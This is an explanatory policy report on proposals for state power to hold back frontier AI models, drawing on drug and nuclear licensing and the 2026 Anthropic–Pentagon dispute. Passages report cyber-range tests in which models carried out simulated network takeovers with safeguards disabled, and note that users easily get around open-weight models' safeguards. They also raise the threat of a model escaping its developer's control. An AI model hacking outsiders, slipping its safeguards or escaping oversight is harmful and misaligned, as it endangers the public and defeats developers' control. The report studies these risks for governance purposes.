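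Daniel Castro, who heads a think tank with funding from several AI companies, told Politico that a company could suffer badly if its rival got approval weeks or months earlier. Drug companies face the same risk, but a patent usually protects a drug for years after approval, while an AI developer's lead may last only months.

Defenders of regulation reply that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules, a point made in the headline of Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The drug industry shows that companies can survive a strong gatekeeper. But this does not answer Peltzman, who was concerned about the drugs that never reached the market.

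Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, makes a different objection in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). He argues that the administration's plan never resembled the FDA. The FDA is a civilian agency, created by Congress, that must consult the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court. The abandoned May draft gave the testing to the NSA, which works in secret. When the FDA turns down a drug, the company learns what it must fix and can resubmit or appeal, whereas Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no reason for restricting its models.

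## The comparison with nuclear licensing

Proposals for AI borrow from two separate systems that control nuclear technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors in the United States much as the FDA approves drugs. The NRC expects companies to build reactors and checks that they are safe. The rules on nuclear weapons are meant to stop knowledge and material from spreading at all. Most AI models would eventually reach customers under reactor-style rules, but most people would never use a model covered by weapons-style rules.

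### How a reactor gets its licence

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes four main kinds of approval:

- A construction permit lets a company build. The company submits a safety analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents, along with an environmental assessment. NRC staff review them, an independent committee of reactor experts gives its advice, and the law requires a public hearing.
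- An operating licence lets the finished plant run. The company submits a final safety analysis with its operating and emergency procedures, and the staff and the committee review the plant again. A hearing takes place only if someone with an interest in the plant asks for one.
- A combined licence, available since 1989, covers both steps. It lists in advance the tests the company must perform and the results that count as a pass. The plant can start once the NRC has verified those results.
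- A design certification approves a standard design without tying it to a site. Later applicants can use the design without reopening the questions that the certification settled. A certification used to last 15 years and now lasts 40, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The company must give the NRC "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public, but it does not have to prove that an accident is impossible.

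The NRC introduced the combined licence because investors feared spending heavily on a plant and then being refused permission to run it, according to NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association. An AI developer could face the same risk if it needed approval only after an expensive training run. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing its tests and pass marks before training began, but neither side could be confident of the result. Engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how it should behave, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it.

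The NRC often took five years or more to review a large reactor, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports advanced designs. The group attributes this partly to the complexity of the plants and partly to the applicants' own business needs.

Nuclear licensing reviews have also been expensive. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists an average of 179,395 staff hours for each of six completed design certifications, or about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour. A combined licence averaged 89,261 hours, or about $33 million including contractors.

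Preparing an application can cost far more than the review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the information for its design certification (World Nuclear News, *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*). The application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with over 2 million pages of supporting material. NEI (2018) expected the NRC's fees for the review to reach $55–65 million, on top of $12 million for eight years of pre-application talks. NEI also complained that staff sometimes asked for more than safety required, although the design had only a third as many safety systems as existing plants.

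The NRC had already answered a similar complaint, that another project would need $800 million to get a licence. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), it said most of this money would go on developing and testing the design. That is a fair point, since a responsible company would do much of the testing anyway. But reviewers' demands also affect how much testing and paperwork a company does, so the fees alone understate the cost of licensing.

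### Did licensing stop the building?

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump blamed the NRC for the decline of nuclear construction. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation by the time of the order. Trump accused the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm of going without nuclear power, and of charging by the hour for slow reviews. Critics of drug approval similarly complain that the FDA is too afraid of approving a harmful product.

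The decline has other explanations. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made it expensive to finance a plant that took a decade to build. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then turned many Americans against nuclear power. These problems would have hurt the industry even if every review had been quick.

More recent projects also failed after passing review. Since the mid-1990s the NRC has certified seven designs and completed licence reviews for 14 new reactors, but only two of the 14 are running. In South Carolina, the owners of two licensed reactors abandoned them half-built in 2017, after costs rose sharply and the main contractor went bankrupt. NuScale's first planned plant, for a group of Utah utilities, was cancelled in 2023 as its target price rose towards $90 per megawatt-hour and too few of the utilities wanted the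 power, Utility Dive reported. About 100 other plants entered licensing but never completed it, "for various reasons", according to the NRC, which may itself have been one of those reasons.

Licensing can also raise the cost of construction. A builder that departs from an approved design may have to wait for permission, even if the change is minor. Power Magazine reported that the NRC now suggests some of the changes it reviewed at Vogtle, the Georgia site of the two completed reactors, "may not have been important to safety". Licensing therefore probably contributed to the decline, but the licensed plants that nobody finished are strong evidence that it was not the only cause.

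Unlike the utilities of the 1980s, AI developers have eager customers and are already spending heavily on data centres. A slow licensing system would therefore be more likely to delay products they were otherwise ready to launch.

### Deadlines for reactor reviews

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to work more efficiently. According to the NRC, it must finish any hearings for certain combined licences within two years of accepting the application. Trump's 2025 order went further and called for final decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within a year on the continued operation of existing ones. Caps on the NRC's hourly fees would enforce these deadlines.

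The NRC dealt with the fees first. In April, Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected that the NRC was writing the fee caps before the deadlines that the caps were supposed to enforce. The NRC adopted the caps in June, in *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), and proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final rule before the commissioners around the end of the year, although Trump's order had set a deadline of 23 November for the new rules.

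In October the NRC also changed its hearings, which had often taken years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should now take about a year. They will start during the staff's review of the application instead of after it.

The NRC can work faster, as its review of TerraPower's plant in Wyoming shows. In March 2026 it approved construction of the plant's reactor, its first approval of a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. The NRC (2026) announced that its staff had finished the technical review in less than 18 months. They had originally scheduled 27, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. But TerraPower had applied in March 2024, so it waited two years in all, and it still needs an operating licence. The review also began before Trump's order,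 so the order can't have been responsible for all of the improvement.

It is too early to tell whether faster reviews will be as careful. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, argues that the reforms will last only if the NRC becomes more efficient while preserving safety oversight and public confidence. Even the new 18-month deadline would be very long for AI, since a review of that length would have outlasted the lead Anthropic expected to have with Mythos.

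### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, has an unusual secrecy rule. Its category of "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data that the government has removed from the category.

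Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. On the usual reading of the law, this applies even to a weapon design that a private citizen works out without seeing any government document. The government has tested that reading in court only once, in the *Progressive* case, which ended without settling the question.

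Suppose Congress applied the same rule to every model above a certain level of hacking ability. A model's weights would become secret as soon as the model reached that level in training. The developer's engineers would need security clearances, which foreign staff generally could not get. The company could not sell access until officials declassified the model, so officials could block its release by doing nothing. A second company that built an equally capable model on its own would face the same restrictions.

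A physicist usually knows when she is designing a bomb, but a developer may not know that a model has passed the threshold until somebody tests it. To comply, the developer would have to treat every large model as secret until it had been tested. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with a product for the general public. It would better suit a narrower target, such as a dangerous training method that only a few researchers need to know. The research classification scheme that Mark and Scher assessed was closer to this narrower approach.

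States control nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections as well as secrecy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that its inspectors mainly count nuclear material, with the help of seals and cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can find that this much plutonium is missing if someone steals it, but a count would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the originals would still be there.

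### Proposals for nuclear-style control of AI

The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. The founders opposed licences and audits for models below the threshold, and wanted individual countries to set the rules about what an AI may say.

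The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping bodies would emerge instead of one. A single international body would not have gatekeeping power if it could only inspect, but the authority OpenAI proposed would have it because it could restrict deployment.

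Belfield's plan is closer to reactor licensing. A developer would notify its government before a very large training run and submit a risk assessment, similar to the safety case for a nuclear plant. The developer might eventually need approval to start training and further approval to release the model. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the advanced chips. An international agency would monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import the chips.

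Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of those also stress how poorly the model fits. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful as a warning. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed after the Second World War, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could object to Belfield's chip agreement for the same reason, since the agreement would build on existing American export controls.

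*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) cites the NRC as one precedent for a new American agency. Sunstein suggests five members, to encourage deliberation, and would prefer them to be independent of the president, but he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions probably prevent Congress from guaranteeing this. Independence matters because a president can otherwise direct the agency's rules. Congress created the NRC as an independent agency, and Trump still ordered it to rewrite its rules. Sunstein leaves open whether the AI commission should be weak or "extraordinarily powerful", so his proposal does not necessarily involve licensing.

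### Where the comparison breaks down

The American government built the first atomic bombs and owned the country's nuclear material before it let private companies build power reactors in 1954. Licensing opened up a technology that the government already controlled and understood. But private companies developed frontier AI models, so an AI licensing agency would have to take control from them while relying heavily on their expertise.

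Reactor regulators also have an agreed way to measure the risk of an accident. Engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. The NRC's usual benchmark is no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, a hundred reactors would average one damaged core a century. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, partly because the danger depends on what its users are trying to do.

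People can measure a risk well and still disagree about how much of it is acceptable. Trump's order rejected the assumption that harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses. In July the NRC proposed to drop its rule that exposure be "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is based on that assumption. An AI regulator would probably face similar disputes with much less data.

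A power reactor also has one main use, generating electricity, which customers can get from another source if the NRC refuses a licence. Refusing to license a frontier model could affect programmers, hospitals and researchers at once, and other models might not be good enough for some of their work.

### What large data centres restore

The comparison works better for the data centres that train frontier models than for the models themselves, because the data centres are expensive, hard to hide and dependent on scarce equipment. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three firms, while each sensitive good on the nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expects a training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

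Inspectors could therefore monitor a large training run, much as they monitor a plant that enriches uranium. Hatz notes that chips would be harder to track than uranium because they are not radioactive. Belfield's approach also depends on the most capable models continuing to need vast amounts of computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or methods of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for it. A rule based on computing power could then miss a dangerous model that a smaller company had trained cheaply.

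Data centres also give a government some control after training. A company needs large numbers of chips to serve millions of customers, so officials could find and stop an unlicensed commercial service. But running a single copy of a model takes far less equipment than training the model. A licence for the data centre could keep a company from training a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop people from running a copy that thieves had stolen or the developer had published.

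## The case for a state power to hold back a model

Drug and reactor licensing show how a state can hold back a product. The safety argument for a similar power over AI models has five premises:

1. Some models can do serious harm to people who never chose to use them.
2. Tests before release can show which models these are.
3. If defenders get such a model before attackers do, it does less harm.
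4. The developer has a financial reason to release the model, so it should not decide alone.
5. A government would decide better than the developer, or at least more legitimately.

Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but not the claim about government can reject the power and prefer another remedy, such as making developers pay for damage their models cause.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

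Patients who take a risky drug have usually agreed to take it, but an AI model can harm people who never agreed to its use and may never have heard of it, such as patients whose hospital loses its records to a hacker using the model.

Some of the best public evidence that models could cause such harm comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network. AISI thinks the takeover would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts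 and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI notes that the test network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network.

A harder test has since weakened that objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

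However, AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone could do with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak, not what an ordinary subscriber could do. There is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can harm outsiders by hacking, but the ranges do not measure how often a model with working safeguards would do so.

### What a test can detect

Zero Energy separated the models clearly enough for a reviewer to spot a large jump in ability. Treating a model's failure as proof that it is safe is riskier. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. AISI warned that the model had got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the equipment, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with the equipment itself. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*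 (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A reviewer who had cleared the model because of the April failure would have been wrong within weeks.

Results also depend on how much text the testers let the model process. AISI limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who let it use more tokens might get further than AISI did.

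Tests also become outdated quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the model took five hours to beat Zero Energy, a range AISI had expected to hold out "for a lot longer". In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

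A defender of the power can reply that officials need only a test that sometimes proves a model dangerous, even if it cannot prove a model safe. AISI's ranges can provide such a test for hacking. This is a good reply, but it limits the power to dangers that somebody can measure. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers developers most want governments to watch (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). One is loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's authority. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

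CAISI, the American testing centre, has published much less about its results. One exception is its joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes found the model far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits or carry out attacks. These findings are useful to defenders, but they do not show that CAISI's tests can keep a dangerous model from the public, because no American agency could have held Kimi K3 back.

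### What defenders do with a head start

The best evidence that early access helps defenders is Project Glasswing, whose first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says the delay freed staff for security work and helped it find and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report.

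Both counts come from Anthropic, and neither measures how many break-ins the extra time prevented. The Glasswing figure is also a count of the flaws partners found, but the benefit comes from repairing them. Somebody has to check each flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. At 180 flaws a day, that work could easily take longer than finding the flaws.

Critics also object that giving some defenders a head start delays access for all the others. A small clinic outside the programme has to wait for the model along with the attackers. But most of the clinic's software probably comes from large companies, and if Microsoft uses its early access to fix Windows, the clinic gets the fix too. Microsoft can't, however, fix mistakes in how the clinic set up its own network. For weak systems, AISI recommends regular updates, strict access controls and good logging, none of which requires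 a frontier model.

### Why the developer should not decide alone

A developer gets much of the profit from an early release and bears only part of the harm. In the invented example from the comparison with drug approval, a 30-day review costs the public $600 million and prevents half of the $50 billion of harm that a dangerous release would cause. If the chance of danger is 5%, the review prevents $1.25 billion of harm on average, so it is worth its cost.

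Suppose the developer would earn $10 million a day from the model and would have to pay for a tenth of any damage. Waiting 30 days would cost it $300 million and save it an average of $125 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would skip the review.

One objection is that developers do hold models back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview when no law required it, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes such restraint spreads, and he describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take an interest in the practice.

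But Amodei does not think this is enough. He argues that a single defector could endanger the public even if most companies operate safely, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His own company, Anthropic, illustrates the problem. Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has committed to 14 days. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks before.

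A stronger objection is that the state could change the developer's incentives without taking over the decision. In the example above, there is a 5% chance of harm, and a review would have a one-in-two chance of preventing it. Given the $300 million cost of waiting, the developer would choose the review if it expected to pay more than $12 billion when the harm occurred ($300 million ÷ 5% ÷ ½). A strict liability law might create that expectation in a very rich company. It would do little to deter a start-up that could not pay, or a developer that expected victims to have trouble proving which model the hacker had used. Khan adds that damages awarded after a catastrophe do not undo it. Liability is therefore a serious alternative for large but bearable losses, but a poor one for the disasters that most worry advocates of the power.

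### Whether a government would decide better

The developer knows its model better than any official does. Amodei conceded in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that regulators in general often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. That was one of his reasons for supporting only transparency laws until 2026.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for federal law that Khan annotated, lists the government's advantages as classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities. A developer can measure how well its model finds flaws in the software of power stations, but it may not know that a foreign intelligence service has already broken into some of them. Khan replies that these advantages are mostly potential. The evaluators would need security clearances and channels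 for receiving other agencies' secrets, and no usable arrangements for this exist. They would also need access to the models and staff with experience of building them, both of which the companies have.

Governments can therefore claim better judgement only if they build a capable testing body and developers cooperate with it. Khan estimates that a draft bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would mean about $100 million a year for CAISI. That is far more than CAISI has had, but Khan still expects it to struggle to match the salaries that developers pay.

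A government has a clearer advantage in reach, because it can bind every developer in the country, including any that would not hold back voluntarily. It also has a better claim to decide for people who are at risk but are not customers, because they can vote against a government but have no say in choosing a company's board. OpenAI accepts in its blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

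The events of 2026 are the best evidence against the claim to legitimacy. Lutnick gave no reasons when he restricted Fable 5, and in October Conner was still asking which models the White House framework covered. Voters cannot judge decisions made under rules they have not seen. A supporter of the power can agree with all of this, because the claim to legitimacy depends on elected representatives passing a law and officials explaining their decisions. But then the argument supports only a power that meets those conditions, which rules out privately pressuring developers even if the officials are right about the danger.

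### Models that nobody can recall

The case for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models. Suppose a dangerous model causes $100 million of damage a day. If it runs on the developer's servers and the developer switches it off after 10 days, the total is $1 billion. If anyone can download it and the damage continues for 300 days until defenders have adapted, the total is $30 billion, or 30 times as much. If reviewing the hosted model is worth the cost, the same review of the open-weight model would be too, even if that model were only a thirtieth as likely to be dangerous. The daily damage would shrink as defenders made repairs, so the actual ratio would be lower than 30, but the open-weight model would still cause the larger loss.

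Open-weight models also have benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. AISI mentions private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and safety research. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

A state could keep some of these benefits by holding back only the weights. The developer would offer the model as an online service first and publish the weights after a review. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in that order, apparently for its own reasons. The model came out in October 2026 and the weights in November, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A regulator with authority over Moonshot could have tested the model in the weeks between, while people could still use it online.

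No American or British regulator had that authority. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, though neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level. In June the US government had let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Five months later, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability on those tests.

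In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

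The gap limits what a national power can achieve. If officials hold back a closed model for a year, attackers will probably have an open-weight equivalent in about six months, so most of the benefit has to come in the first few months. Even then, holding the model back helps only to the extent that attackers could get past its safeguards. If the safeguards work, defenders already have a head start until the open-weight equivalent appears.

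Holding back a closed model may delay its open-weight equivalent. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, as Anthropic alleges, they will find a model harder to copy if it is not on the market.

For open-weight models, the power would be most useful against a domestic developer whose model was well ahead of any that people could already download. Blocking a model that merely matched Kimi K3.1 Pro would deprive users of its benefits but do little to hinder attackers. But the White House framework exempts all open models, even one that was far ahead.

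### Anthropic's requests, from June to November

Anthropic has asked for more state power than its main rivals have asked for, and its requests have grown. In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified testers would examine the models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

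Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes detailed rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required tests or reports, if its outside evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

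These rules would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic admits that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on the model's abilities may make sense later.

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, officials could stop a release only if the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). Any threshold can be criticized for implying that harm just below it is acceptable, as TechSpot did when it mocked this one for allowing $999 million of damage and 49 deaths. A lower threshold would give officials more reasons to intervene.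 The Commerce Department would also have to convince a federal judge, which Lutnick did not have to do before he restricted Fable 5.

Amodei's November plan covers more than releases. It would also let the government block the training of a frontier model, or its use inside the company, if either presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". The reasoning is that a model can escape control or be stolen before it has any customers. If that is right, a review just before release comes too late. But officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, and the best tests need a finished one.

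The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose, using invented figures, that the next model would take 120 days to build at the old pace, and that the newest model doubles the pace of research as soon as staff may use it. With no wait, the work would take 60 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would lengthen it to 67 days. A 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei suggests, would lengthen it to 105 days and remove most of the time saved.

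Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic calls the offer a first small step and says the company may lengthen the wait. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

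### OpenAI, state legislators and advocates of a ban

OpenAI's June blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before the most capable models reach the public, once CAISI had the staff and skills for it. CAISI could recommend changes, but "not approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but they worked from other OpenAI documents.

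For catastrophic risks, Khan considers the lack of any power to stop a release the weakest point in the design. She argues that the deadline adds to the problem because the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, and she suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. But she also sees value in OpenAI's approach, which keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its public. In late November, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but according to Parekh, they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

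Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California were alarmed by reports of AI agents hacking companies. They asked AI developers to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify, but did not ask for a veto over releases (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but stressed that an agreement among companies would not replace legislation.

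Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of 20 years for developers who break the rules, according to TechSpot. Such a ban would be stricter than a power to hold back models, but it would rely less on officials' judgment in one way. Officials would have to decide whether a system fell under the ban, but they could not approve a banned system on the grounds that its safeguards seemed good enough.

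| | Compulsory tests? | Could the state stop a release? | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes, by independent evaluators | Yes, under several of its options | Not proposed |
| Amodei's November plan | Yes, by agencies or testers they license | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Yes, by CAISI | No | Not proposed |
| State legislators' September statement | Not addressed | Not addressed | It asks developers to agree on a pace |
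| Sanders's bill | Not the main mechanism | Yes, for superintelligent AI | Yes, for superintelligent AI |

Congress may soon have to choose among these designs. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Associated Press that AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed.

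Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from some of the rules they propose. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei is asking the government to impose his proposals on all frontier companies, and that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. A company that already pays for extensive testing loses less from a testing law than a rival that does not. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. But Anthropic's framework would also expose it to fines and bans, which is some evidence of sincerity. A company's motive matters most where the evidence comes from the company itself, as with the flaws that Glasswing's partners found, and much less for the evidence from AISI's ranges, since AISI sells no models.

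## The case against: abuse, delay and market power

Many critics of state control accept that a frontier model can be dangerous. Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, calls the federal government's initial intentions justifiable, but opposes a review that ends in government sign-off because of how later officials could use it.

### Political favours and changes to a model's answers

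The abuse argument starts from unequal bargaining power. A developer waiting to launch loses revenue every day, while the official holding up the launch loses nothing. The official can therefore ask for something unrelated to safety, and the developer has good reason to agree quietly. Loesel imagines that an official today might want proof that a model won't help users build a cyberweapon, but a later administration might tell the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

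Conner writes in an article for the Center for American Progress that, because nobody has published the rules for choosing trusted partners, the administration could secretly give the newest model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

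No public evidence shows that American officials have approved a model's release in exchange for a political favour. But critics can cite the same administration's use of a different power against an AI developer in 2026, which a federal judge found was meant to punish the company's speech.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

This dispute concerned government purchasing, not public access. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out its history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans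 or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Lin observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

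Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Amodei. Michael called Anthropic a hostile party in the memo, but two days after writing it he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

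### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government had by then retreated from its main allegation, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon had installed it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and the reasons it gave were largely things the company had said in public.

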